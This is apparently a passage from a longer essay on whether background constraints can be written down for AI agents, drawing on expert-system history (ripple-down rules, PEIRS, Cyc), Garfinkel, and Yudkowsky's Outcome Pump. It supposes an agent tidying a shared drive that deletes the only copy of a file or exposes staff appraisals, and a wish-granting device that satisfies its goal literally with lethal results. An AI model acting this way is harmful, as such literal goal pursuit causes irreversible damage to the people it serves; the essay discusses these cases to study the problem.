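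Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. They then recruited adults who had never tutored mathematics, divided them into groups that received different guidance, and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts' average for the same mistakes.

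| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts. They scored 0.52 points higher than novices with guidance from interviews, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell.

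Their results also support a less interesting explanation, that the layout of the guidance mattered. When GPT-4o had to fit what it found in the conversations into three steps, its guidance worked no better than the three steps from the interviews, so access to the experts' behaviour was not enough. The interview framework was awkward for a beginner, with two steps that each offered ten options.

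The advantage over the interview guidance was also almost entirely in caring (0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The second of the eight steps in GPT-4o's guidance was to acknowledge the student's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. About 60% of replies from this group opened with phrases like "Good try". The interview framework also included encouragement, but as one option in each of the two long lists. The experts had put this knowledge into words, but the framework made it easy to overlook.

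In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, using different guidance each time. Tips from a college's web page for tutors, which had nothing to do with mathematics, produced overall scores about as high as the guidance from the conversations. The replies based on the tips scored higher for caring but 0.40 points lower for usefulness. So GPT-4o does seem to have found something specific to mathematics tutoring in the conversations, though much of its advantage over the interviews may have come from advice that any tutor-training course would include.

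GPT-4o's ratings also call for caution because it was judging the effects of guidance it had written. The researchers had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well for usefulness (0.54). Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, produced a similar pattern of scores. But GPT-4o rated the replies it wrote with this guidance 0.68 points higher than the human experts' replies, so its scores cannot be used to measure how much of the experts' knowledge the guidance captured. No child read the novices' replies, so the study does not show whether the guidance would help anyone learn.

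The method also needs a capable model. When the researchers repeated the test of written replies with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, the results were largely the same as with GPT-4o. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, guidance from the conversations did worse than guidance from the interviews.

### What an observer can state

Polanyi's remark is about the person who has the knowledge, and someone else may be able to state what that person can't. No shopper could have reported that position affected their choice of stockings, but Nisbett and Wilson described the effect in a sentence. Berry and Broadbent's participants struggled to describe a factory whose behaviour, apart from the random changes, fits into one short equation.

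However, an observer needs information that the expert lacks. Nisbett and Wilson could compare the choices of many shoppers, and Berry and Broadbent knew the equation because someone had programmed the factory with it. Michalski's program had 290 diagnosed plants, and GPT-4o had 320 conversations with an expert's reply to each. Without such information, an observer may do no better than a knowledge engineer taking notes from an expert.

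The observer's rule may also differ from what the expert knows. The induced rule for purple seed stain sorted the plants in one collection without describing the disease. Such a rule can match the expert on ordinary cases and fail on an unusual one. Nobody can ask the expert to justify it, because the expert never held it.

Background constraints are harder to observe than diagnoses because people mostly respect them by not doing something. When a careful colleague tidies a shared drive and leaves the only copy of a file in place, nothing on the drive shows that she considered deleting it. If anyone kept a record, an observer could learn about the constraint from the times she stopped to ask somebody, or from complaints about less careful colleagues.

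### Garfinkel's impossible homework

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes an exercise he gave his students that comes closer than any of these experiments to testing whether people can write down background assumptions. Each student took a short, ordinary conversation and wrote what the speakers had said on the left side of a sheet of paper and what they had understood they were talking about on the right.

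In the example Garfinkel prints, a husband tells his wife that Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. The right side explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that the husband was bringing him home from nursery school, and that the boy had always had to be lifted to reach the meter before. The wife asks whether he took Dana to the record store. According to the right side, she already knew that he had stopped there, either on the way to fetch Dana or on the way back. She can tell from the parking meter that he also stopped somewhere with Dana, and she is asking whether that was the same stop.

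The students filled in the left side easily but found the right side much harder. Garfinkel asked them to make the right side more accurate, clear and distinct, and when they did, he asked again. Finally he told them to assume that he would know only what he could learn from reading their words literally. They gave up and complained that the task was impossible.

Their main difficulty was that every explanation they added contained new expressions that Garfinkel could ask them to explain, so the task grew as they worked on it. With enough time and paper, they could have finished copying out a long but fixed list. He concluded that the speakers shared a way of interpreting each other's words, rather than a stock of unspoken statements that somebody could write out in full.

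This was a classroom demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. Garfinkel alone decided whether an explanation was clear enough, and he did not measure how far the students got. His last demand was also unreasonable, since nobody understands a text without bringing some knowledge to it. The first version of the right side already helped an ordinary reader a great deal.

The students also differed from the other people in these studies. They were not experts, and the knowledge was neither a bodily skill nor a routine they had long ago stopped noticing. They could explain any single remark as soon as Garfinkel asked. They failed only when they had to explain everything in advance to someone who would take nothing for granted.

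A manager who wrote "do not delete the only copy of a file" could face the same kind of questioning. Does a printout count as another copy? Does an earlier version with half the comments, or an attachment in a former employee's mailbox? The manager could probably answer each question immediately, but would be unlikely to think of them all before the agent started work.

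## Can constraints be collected by correcting mistakes?

A manager who struggles to define "copy" in advance can usually say at once why a particular file should have stayed where it was. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, working in Sydney in the late 1980s, devised ripple-down rules to use this ability. The expert waits until the program makes a mistake, then identifies how the case differs from an earlier one, so he does not have to list what he knows.

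### Four years of repairs to GARVAN-ES1

The method grew out of frustration with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at Sydney's Garvan Institute that interpreted thyroid tests. The system added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners decide what to do. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year.

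Compton maintained it. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, Compton (2013) recalls that the knowledge base doubled in size in four years while accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. At 6,000 reports a year, that is a fall from about 240 errors to about 18. So half of the final knowledge base was added to correct most of the 4% of reports that the original half got wrong.

R1 also kept growing after Digital put it to work, but Digital kept changing its computers. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, says that GARVAN-ES1 interpreted results from a laboratory unit that stayed the same. If so, most of the added rules must have come from knowledge the experts had not supplied at the start. But the patients may have changed. When Compton's group later needed stable data for an experiment, they chose a period when the pattern of cases did not appear to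 be shifting.

Menzies also plotted the size of the knowledge base over time to see whether it was nearing completion. A straight line fitted the points about as well as a curve that levels off, and the institute retired the system before anyone could tell which was right.

### Justifying a conclusion

Compton and Jansen concluded that the experts had not been withholding rules. At the Garvan Institute, an expert would typically look at a case, make a recommendation and, if asked, name some features of the case that supported it. In their view, experts justify their conclusions, making up the justification to suit the situation, and never explain how they reached them.

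Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the method with animals. Someone who has to tell a frog from a leopard can say that the frog croaks. Toads also croak, so to tell a frog from a toad he needs another feature, such as the toad's short back legs. Croaking was a good reason to choose "frog" over "leopard", and he had no reason to mention legs until he had to consider a toad. If an engineer had recorded his first answer as the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", the rule would have misclassified the toad.

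This view and Clancey's similar view from 1993 are not independent. Compton says a 1988 talk by Clancey was one of the things that encouraged him to publish.

Menzies cites an experiment by Mildred Shaw that gives the argument some support. Geologists each built a knowledge base, then reviewed their own and one another's twelve weeks later. One understood only about three-fifths of her own and agreed with 8.3% of a colleague's. Menzies accepts that such evidence is suggestive rather than convincing. The word "never" also seems too strong, since people who think aloud can report accurately what they are attending to. But ripple-down rules depend on a weaker claim, that an expert shown two cases can say what distinguishes them.

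### How ripple-down rules work

A ripple-down knowledge base is a tree. Each rule has some conditions, a conclusion and up to two links, one to follow if the conditions hold and one to follow if they fail. The program finds an answer like this:

1. It starts at Rule 0, which has no conditions and therefore always holds. Its conclusion is the default, such as "no thyroid disorder".
2. Whenever a rule holds, the program notes its conclusion and follows the "holds" link to look for exceptions.
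3. Whenever a rule fails, the program follows the "fails" link to the next alternative.
4. When there is no link left to follow, the answer is the conclusion of the last rule that held.

If the expert disagrees with the answer, he adds a rule:

1. He states the correct conclusion.
2. The program displays the new case beside the one that originally prompted the faulty rule, which Compton and Jansen called its cornerstone case.
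3. The expert picks one or more differences between the two cases, and these become the conditions of the new rule.
4. The program attaches the new rule at the point where the case left the tree, and stores the case with it as its cornerstone.

In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule. Gaines and Compton work through two corrections using real thyroid cases. T3 and FTI measure thyroid hormone in the blood, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses are code numbers, and each rule except Rule 0 has the number of the case that prompted it.

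| Rule | Conditions | Diagnosis | Case 41 | Case 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 00 | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | T3 high, TSH high, FTI normal, antithyroid true | 46 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | T3 low, FTI low | 32 | Holds | Holds |
| 25 (exception to Rule 2) | TSH high | 11 | Holds | Fails, as there is no TSH result |
| **Program's answer** | | | 11 | 32 |
| **Correct answer** | | | 15 | 14 |

Rule 25 gave the wrong answer for case 41, so the expert compared case 41 with case 25. One difference was that the record described patient 41 as sick and patient 25 as not sick. Another was a borderline high TSH reading in case 41. The expert chose sickness alone as the condition for a new rule, which the program stored as an exception to Rule 25.

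For case 79 the last rule to hold was Rule 2, so the comparison was with case 2. That patient had a normal TSH result and no mark for hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid), whereas patient 79 had the mark and no TSH result. The expert used both differences in the new rule. He also used his own judgement to add the condition that the patient was sick, which was true of both patients and so only made the rule narrower. Rule 25 had failed for case 79, so the program put the new rule on Rule 25's "fails" link.

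This part of the tree then looked like this:

- Rule 2: if T3 and FTI are low, the diagnosis is 32.
  - Except, Rule 25: if TSH is high, it is 11.
    - Except, Rule 41: if the patient is also sick, it is 15.
  - Otherwise, Rule 79: if TSH is missing and the patient is hypothyroid and sick, it is 14.

Rule 41 can change the answer only for patients who would otherwise have got Rule 25's answer, and Rule 79 only for those who would have got Rule 2's. The rule the expert added with TEIRESIAS had no such limit.

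Damage is still possible, though limited. The expert has to exclude only the cornerstone case, and Rule 25 may have correctly diagnosed many other patients since then. If some of them were sick, Rule 41 would misdiagnose the next patient like them. Brian Gaines suggested storing every case the program sees and checking each new rule against all of them.

The method also depends on what the record contains. Two patients with different diagnoses may have identical records. No recorded feature can then separate them, so the expert has to think of something new to record. Gaines and Compton count this as an advantage over programs that induce rules from a fixed set of features.

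### PEIRS and its successors

Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, replacing its roughly 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones. Rules went into the new system at about ten an hour, compared with about two a day for the old one. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because years of work on the first version had already clarified the material that the second covered.

PEIRS was a better test because its rules were new. It interpreted a range of chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1990, and it was the first system built with ripple-down rules to enter routine use. A staff pathologist who could not program added over 950 rules in the first nine months, alongside his normal duties. The system eventually had 2,000 rules, according to *Paul Compton's home page*. Menzies reports that it covered about a fifth of human biochemistry, that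 its diagnoses were 99% accurate, and that a system of this size needed a few minutes of maintenance a day. The group paying for PEIRS budgeted permanently for maintenance because they never expected the knowledge base to be finished.

Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, sells a commercial version to laboratories. By 2009, according to Richards, 14 laboratories had used it to build about 100 knowledge bases, which had processed about 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute on average, even in knowledge bases with thousands of rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, by Compton, Peters and colleagues, used the company's logs to show that experts were still adding rules after years of use, and were no slower at adding them to older knowledge bases.

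Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) gives figures for April to September 2011, when 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories handled over 7.5 million reports. The system passed 85.4% of them without a manual check, leaving about 1.1 million for people to check. The percentage measures how much checking the laboratories avoided, not how many of the unchecked reports were wrong.

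These results are good evidence that specialists can maintain a large knowledge base themselves, which the MYCIN team hoped for but never achieved in routine use. Most of the figures come from the method's inventors or the company that sells it, but laboratories also kept paying for the product and adding rules.

### Repeated rules, case order and simulated experts

PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case, so an expert who wanted two comments on the same report had to write a rule for the combination. Dazeley and Kang, in *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction*, describe a later version that removes this limit. The program tests all the exceptions to a rule instead of stopping at the first that holds, and collects a conclusion from each branch. In this version, a new rule must exclude every stored case that could reach it, rather than just one, but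 Richards reports that experts usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of these cases.

The later version can also make the expert repeat work. If one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies, a toad that croaks and eats flies will satisfy both, and the expert has to correct the same mistake twice. Commercial systems now automatically copy the first correction to the other rules that made the mistake.

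The order in which cases arrive also affects the tree. In Richards's example, an expert who sees a leopard first may write that an animal with black spots is a leopard, then need an exception for a spotted toad. If the toad had come first, the expert would probably have written a better leopard rule and needed no exception. Two laboratories with the same patients could therefore end up with different rules. In simulations, though, knowledge bases built from cases in random order were at least as compact and accurate as those produced by rule induction.

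The simulations are open to criticism. Dazeley and Kang call evaluation one of the greatest difficulties in the field, and say that most research on ripple-down rules has used simulated experts. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* tested the later version in this way. A simulated expert is another program that uses its existing rules for the subject to choose the conditions of each new rule. Researchers can run it on thousands of cases, which no pathologist would have time for. But the program's rules are already complete and written down, so these tests leave out the difficulty that the method was supposed to overcome, which is that human experts have trouble stating what they know. Menzies complained more generally that the few experiments on knowledge acquisition were poorly controlled.

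### Warnings about unusual cases

When a knowledge base grows by correction, somebody has to notice the errors, which at first means checking every answer. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, tried to reduce the checking by having the program flag cases that looked unfamiliar. They mention a possibly apocryphal expert system that reported a man as pregnant based on his laboratory results, because nobody had entered the fact that only women become pregnant.

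For each path through the tree, their program recorded the values from earlier patients, including values that the rules on that path did not use. If a new patient had a value outside that record, the program issued a warning. For example, it would issue one if a man's results followed a path that only women's results had followed before.

They ran 21,822 thyroid cases through a system that started with no rules, using a simulated expert to make corrections. When the expert corrected every error, the system warned about 92% of them. When the expert corrected only the errors that came with a warning, as would happen if nobody checked the rest, the figure fell to 86%. The system then missed errors in 0.4% of all cases, or nearly 90 patients. About 15% of cases set off a needless warning. In tic-tac-toe, where the meaning of each square depends on the others, the system missed 28% of errors.

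An earlier study with a human expert had gone better. The expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, and the program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases.

Compton and Preston's group examined 47 of the errors their program had missed on the thyroid data. Nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result did not matter, but several together did. Each value had appeared in earlier cases, and the program could detect unfamiliar values but not unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones.

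### Correcting an agent on a shared drive

Background constraints look well suited to this method. Suppose an agent's general rule is to delete drafts more than a year old, and it deletes the only surviving copy of a client's comments. The manager, shown that file beside a draft the agent was right to delete, will say immediately that nobody had another copy, and her answer becomes an exception to the rule. A month later the agent keeps an empty document because no other copy exists, and the manager adds an exception to the exception. She never has to define "copy" for a reader who takes nothing for granted, which is the kind of explanation Garfinkel asked his students to give. Her corrections would probably be short, too, since the average rule in PEIRS had only one or two conditions.

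Such rules could also be just one part of the agent. Compton describes several projects in which ripple-down rules correct the output of another system, which may have learned from data. The other system's answer stands unless a rule overrides it. A similar layer of rules could block some of an agent's actions if it had access to the relevant facts. If the layer had only the name, age and size of each file, the manager could not express her exception until somebody added a check for other copies.

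The pathology laboratories had an advantage that an office may lack. An expert could easily notice a faulty comment and correct it in about a minute before the report went out, so the mistake did no lasting harm.

Some mistakes an agent could make on a shared drive are hard to trace or undo. If the agent renames a spreadsheet, the manager may notice nothing, and a colleague's report will fail at the end of the month for no obvious reason. If it opens a folder of staff appraisals to the whole company, somebody may notice within the hour, but closing the folder will not make people forget what they have read. A deleted file may be gone for good. In each case the manager could write an excellent rule afterwards, but only after the harm was done.

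Ripple-down rules do not prevent the first mistake of each kind, because an exception enters the tree only after a case has gone wrong. Until then, the general rule applies. Compton and Preston's group observe that even when tests show a system makes few errors, we generally do not know what those errors are, when they will occur or how much they will matter.

The laboratories relied on an expert to guard against first mistakes. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), the manual for the commercial version, states that the software shows every first-of-a-kind report to the expert for approval before release. The expert can then choose which later reports of that kind go out automatically.

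An office could use this arrangement by having the agent submit a plan or practise on a duplicate of the drive. Either would let the manager correct some mistakes before they became irreversible, though practice on a duplicate would miss damage that appears elsewhere, such as the failure of the colleague's monthly report. She could also invent test cases, which ripple-down rules allow, but she would have to think of them first, and Compton and Jansen found that experts' answers become speculative for cases outside their experience.

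An agent that asks for approval only when something is new has to recognise that it is new. A draft that is the only copy may have a similar name, age and size to hundreds of drafts that the manager was happy to lose.

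## Could common sense be written down in advance?

With ripple-down rules, an assumption enters the system only after a case has gone wrong. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write the assumptions down in advance. His project, Cyc, began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later moved to a company, Cycorp. Its staff spent about four decades entering everyday knowledge by hand, including facts as plain as "You have to be awake to eat."

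### One cause for two problems

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck to programs' lack of ordinary knowledge about the world. People fall back on general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, but an expert system had none to fall back on. Its builders could not copy this knowledge from books, because an encyclopedia's writers assume that readers already know, for example, that an object can't be in two places at once.

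The same lack made new knowledge slow to enter. People usually learn about a new thing by relating it to something similar and noting the differences. Engineers already did this in a small way by copying and editing existing rules, but a system with a few hundred entries seldom contains one close enough to copy. With a large store, Lenat and colleagues expected most new entries to be edited copies. For instance, once somebody had described lions, describing panthers would require adding little or no common sense knowledge.

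In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat called part of this view the Breadth Hypothesis. It holds that to act intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an enemy to contain. Feigenbaum, who had long argued that a program's power comes from its knowledge, co-authored the 1991 version with Lenat.

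### How a general fact could supply exceptions

Lenat and colleagues illustrated their argument with a rule that any physician would accept: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails if the patient lies, but in an ordinary expert system "asked in interview" is only the name of a function that returns yes, no or unknown. Engineers would probably add an exception after a wrong diagnosis. They would then have to list the subjects people lie about and revise the list as attitudes changed.

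Cyc was meant to work out such exceptions from general facts. The table translates part of its early entry for "Communicating".

| Part of the entry | What it means |
|---|---|
| Kind of: Informing | To communicate is to inform somebody. |
| Actors: communicator a, recipient b, message c | One party sends a message to another. |
| Constraint: CanUnderstand b a c | The recipient must be able to understand the message. |
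| Constraint: Desires a (Communicating a b c) | The communicator must want to send it. |

The program would use the entry like this:

1. The expert points to "Querying" as the general kind of thing that "asked in interview" is. Querying is a kind of two-way communication.
2. The program collects the constraints on each part of a two-way communication. It also finds that the people involved must remember things accurately.
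3. It reverses each constraint to get a way in which the interview could fail.

The patient may therefore have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply. The program also produces the possibility that the doctor did not want to ask the question. It could treat this as unlikely because another entry describes patients as people who receive a service from doctors.

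Davis had seen no easy way to work out from a knowledge base's contents what it lacked. Lenat's example offers a partial solution for exceptions that follow from general facts somebody has already entered, but it does not produce a complete list. A more detailed entry would yield more exceptions, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know". Lenat and colleagues accepted that nobody could claim to have fully described a complicated real-world action, though they expected further exceptions to be less and less likely.

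### Finding what writers leave out

To find the missing knowledge, the team began with encyclopedia articles. They encoded what an article stated, then wrote down what its readers had to know already. Their first article described coke, a fuel made from coal, as hard, gray and porous. Readers must know that coke is hard compared with other solid fuels, but not compared with steel, and that people make coke because it is worth more to them than the coal. The team was surprised by how often the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

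Each fact the Cyc team added could itself need explaining, and this difficulty had defeated Garfinkel's students. Lenat and colleagues reported that in practice the explanations soon ended in basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics. The results may differ because Garfinkel kept asking his students for more, whereas the Cyc team decided for itself when to stop. It wrote questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer and added facts when the program got one wrong.

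*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a similar method that used random pieces of text. A reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows that "its" refers to the horse, but would take it to mean the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". The staff would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for a more general statement, such as that animals have heads.

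General statements greatly reduced the number of rules the staff had to write. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that nothing belongs to two groups unless one group is part of the other.

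By the late 1980s the team had moved from entries like the one for "Communicating" to a formal logical language, CycL. They needed it for statements such as one country's belief about what another country wants. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this kind of logic with the statement that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The rule is that every parent loves each of their children. If somebody sees their daughter take her first step, the program can combine this rule with others about daughters, first steps, happiness and smiling to infer that the parent is smiling. Since some parents do not love their children, the inference is a strong argument but not a proof.

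### Why Cyc needed contexts

Most everyday statements are true only under conditions that nobody mentions. One example in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is wrong in a dark room and may be wrong during heart surgery.

At first the team tried to make each statement independent of any particular situation and put them all in one pool. Later they assigned every statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The statement about noses belongs to a context in which the people are sighted and there is enough light. "You cannot see anything" belongs to a context of total darkness, so the two no longer contradict each other. To use a statement in a different context, the program has to bring along any assumptions the two contexts do not share.

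Contexts also keep statements short, because a fact in the 2023 context doesn't have to begin with "In the year 2023". A context can also hold fiction or mistaken beliefs. If a new statement seemed to contradict an old one, a software tool alerted the staff, who worked out the context in which each was true. As with ripple-down rules, they often discovered an assumption only when two cases conflicted.

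Lenat lists an office among the situations for which the staff were writing contexts. Such a context might state that somebody can restore a deleted file, assuming the office keeps backups. An AI agent tidying a shared drive would still have to find out whether the office it works in keeps them. The written assumptions are also incomplete. Lenat and Marcus point out that one could say an unlimited number of things about a single car accident, and that nobody will ever state most of them.

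Even within its context, a statement was usually true only by default. Cyc originally gave each statement a numerical certainty factor, as MYCIN did, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The staff switched to recording that one statement was more likely than another, the kind of judgement MYCIN's experts had found easier.

### What the team planned and what they built

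The original plan was to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, then hire 10 to 50 people to add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. At one paragraph per person per day, Lenat and colleagues estimated that the second stage would take about 150 person-years.

| | Plan in 1985 | Reported in 1995 | Reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the start | About 10 years | 11 years | Almost 40 years |
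| Work | About 150 person-years for the second stage | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Size | About 30,000 articles | About 1 million statements, using 100,000 concepts | Tens of millions of statements |
| Contexts | Not part of the plan | Hundreds | About 10,000 with names |
| Uses | A foundation for other AI programs | Prototypes, such as one that found impossible entries in personnel records | Applications including medical research with the Cleveland Clinic |

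The total work was about thirteen times the estimate for the second stage, but the goal had also changed. By 1995 Lenat described the task as writing down what documents leave out and no longer mentioned finishing an encyclopedia.

The later figures are uncertain because they come from the project itself and nobody has explained how the statements were counted. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a marketing document, also gives "tens of millions" of rules. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million and the cost at $200 million, or about $100,000 per person-year.

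If the figure of 30 million is right, the staff produced about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. Lenat had expected entry to become much easier as the knowledge base grew, but on these figures the rate rose by only about half over almost thirty years. This comparison is rough because the person-years include programming as well as entry, and one general statement may replace thousands of specific ones.

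In 1995 Lenat also expected Cyc to begin learning by reading, now that it had a million statements to start from. According to Lenat and Marcus, software sped up entry, but in 2023 people were still checking every statement by hand.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use. A new company, Lucid, was already working with the Cleveland Clinic and was in talks with other potential users. In a research project with the clinic, Cyc searched for chains of biological causes that could connect a patient's mutation to a disease. One chain, from a mutation to osteoporosis, also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of these chains were correct. It is also unclear how much the project depended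 on common sense rather than on the biology that its staff must have added.

### Why did Cyc fall short?

In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, a sympathetic obituary, Marcus acknowledges that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it as a failure. They disagree about what went wrong.

A manageable number of rules could cover an endless number of common-sense facts, provided that the exceptions are manageable too. Cyc's designers never intended to list every fact. A short set of general rules can answer questions that nobody has thought of, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Some people still conclude that nobody can list common sense. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, doubted that everyday understanding consists of facts at all. The endless exceptions to the doctor's rule and the endless details of a car accident seem to support this view.

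There is good evidence that inference was an obstacle. Cyc's general reasoning program could work with anything expressible in CycL but was extremely slow, so the team wrote over 1,100 faster programs for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admits that the general program had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team had switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc could therefore store a fact without being able to use it in time.

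To write some of the faster programs, Cyc's staff had to elicit experts' shortcuts as well as their facts, which brought back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. When Cyc reached the right answer too slowly, the staff showed its reasoning to experts and asked how they avoided all those steps.

Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. He concluded that logic alone is not enough to describe the world. If he is right, Cyc's difficulties came partly from its logical notation, and people might do better at writing common sense in another form.

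### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had by then overtaken it. Cyc could reject a model's false statements, generate true ones to train it on, draw further conclusions from a conversation, and explain answers with their sources. The model could also suggest new entries for Cyc.

The Cyc team had tried a small part of this by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL. The result looked nearly right at first, but it said that the date was touching the object. The team still thought that correcting such drafts might take less work than translating from English without them. The paper does not report a test of a complete combined system.

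Lenat died in 2023. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses the earlier paper's requirements for trustworthy AI using a different method of reasoning. It describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, with a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp.

Part of Lenat's original case for writing common sense by hand was wrong. In 1995 he argued that statistics could not determine who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models trained on text now routinely interpret such pronouns correctly, although texts seldom state the facts involved.

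### No agreed test of completeness

Cyc is strong evidence that people can write down a very large number of everyday facts, including ones they would normally never state, but it is much weaker evidence about how many they missed. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. The number of statements in Cyc is no substitute for such an evaluation, and Lenat himself called that number a red herring.

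The 1985 plan proposed measuring progress by the number of new common-sense entries each article required. At the time, the average was dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles it would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. They wrote that it would be an interesting finding about common sense if the rate did not fall. Lenat's 1995 and 2023 papers do not give the later rate, so we cannot tell from them whether the team was running out of things to add.

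Even a low rate would have shown only that Cyc had most of the common sense needed to read an encyclopedia. Tidying a shared drive requires other knowledge, such as that the person who asked for a file may not be the only one who uses it. Testing whether Cyc had enough of that knowledge would have meant giving it office tasks its staff had not seen, and recording whether each failure came from a missing fact or from a fact that the program had but did not find in time.

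## Does the difficulty with expertise carry over to background constraints?

Cyc's staff spent decades writing down what everybody knows, and nobody can say how much they missed. A manager writing instructions for an AI agent seems to face the same problem. The history of expert systems suggests this argument:

1. Experts could not list in advance everything they relied on.
2. Background constraints are at least as hard to list as expert knowledge.
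3. An agent needs the constraints that nobody listed.
4. So no list written in advance is enough.

Several writers on AI have reached the same conclusion, though mostly without relying on what happened to expert systems.

### Wishes and contracts

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets the outcome its owner specified. The owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the owner sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner adds a condition against explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

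Each failure requires another condition in the wish, and Yudkowsky sees no end to these additions: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He compares the expanding wish to the calculators in his parable *Artificial Addition*, whose builders do not know how addition works and enter every sum by hand.

The parable could also support the opposite conclusion. The builders' table never ends because they have missed the rule for adding, which is short. An endless list of exceptions may likewise mean only that nobody has found the general rule. Yudkowsky answers that people value many separate things, so a full description of their judgements would be finite but long. He supports this with examples, such as whether it would be acceptable for the family dog to die in the rescue, but does not try to prove it.

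Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give an AI system to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out conditions even though it looks complete. The buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Economists and lawyers have found many reasons for such omissions. The table applies five of these reasons to the shared drive.

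| Why the writer leaves a gap | Example on the shared drive |
|---|---|
| She does not think of the circumstance | She forgets that an old draft may be the only copy. |
| Covering it would cost too much effort | She could trace every spreadsheet that another file looks up, but it would take a week. |
| She cannot describe it clearly, or nobody could check it | She wants to keep "anything the client might care about". |
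| She expects to revise the terms later | She plans to look at the new folders on Friday and then decide about the rest. |
| She expects somebody else to fill the gap | She assumes the records manager will settle any doubtful cases. |

Only the first reason, and perhaps part of the third, resembles the experts' difficulty. Even if people could recall everything they knew, they would write incomplete instructions, because writing everything down is often not worth the effort. The conclusion that lists will have gaps therefore does not depend on tacit knowledge.

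### Easy to say, easy to forget

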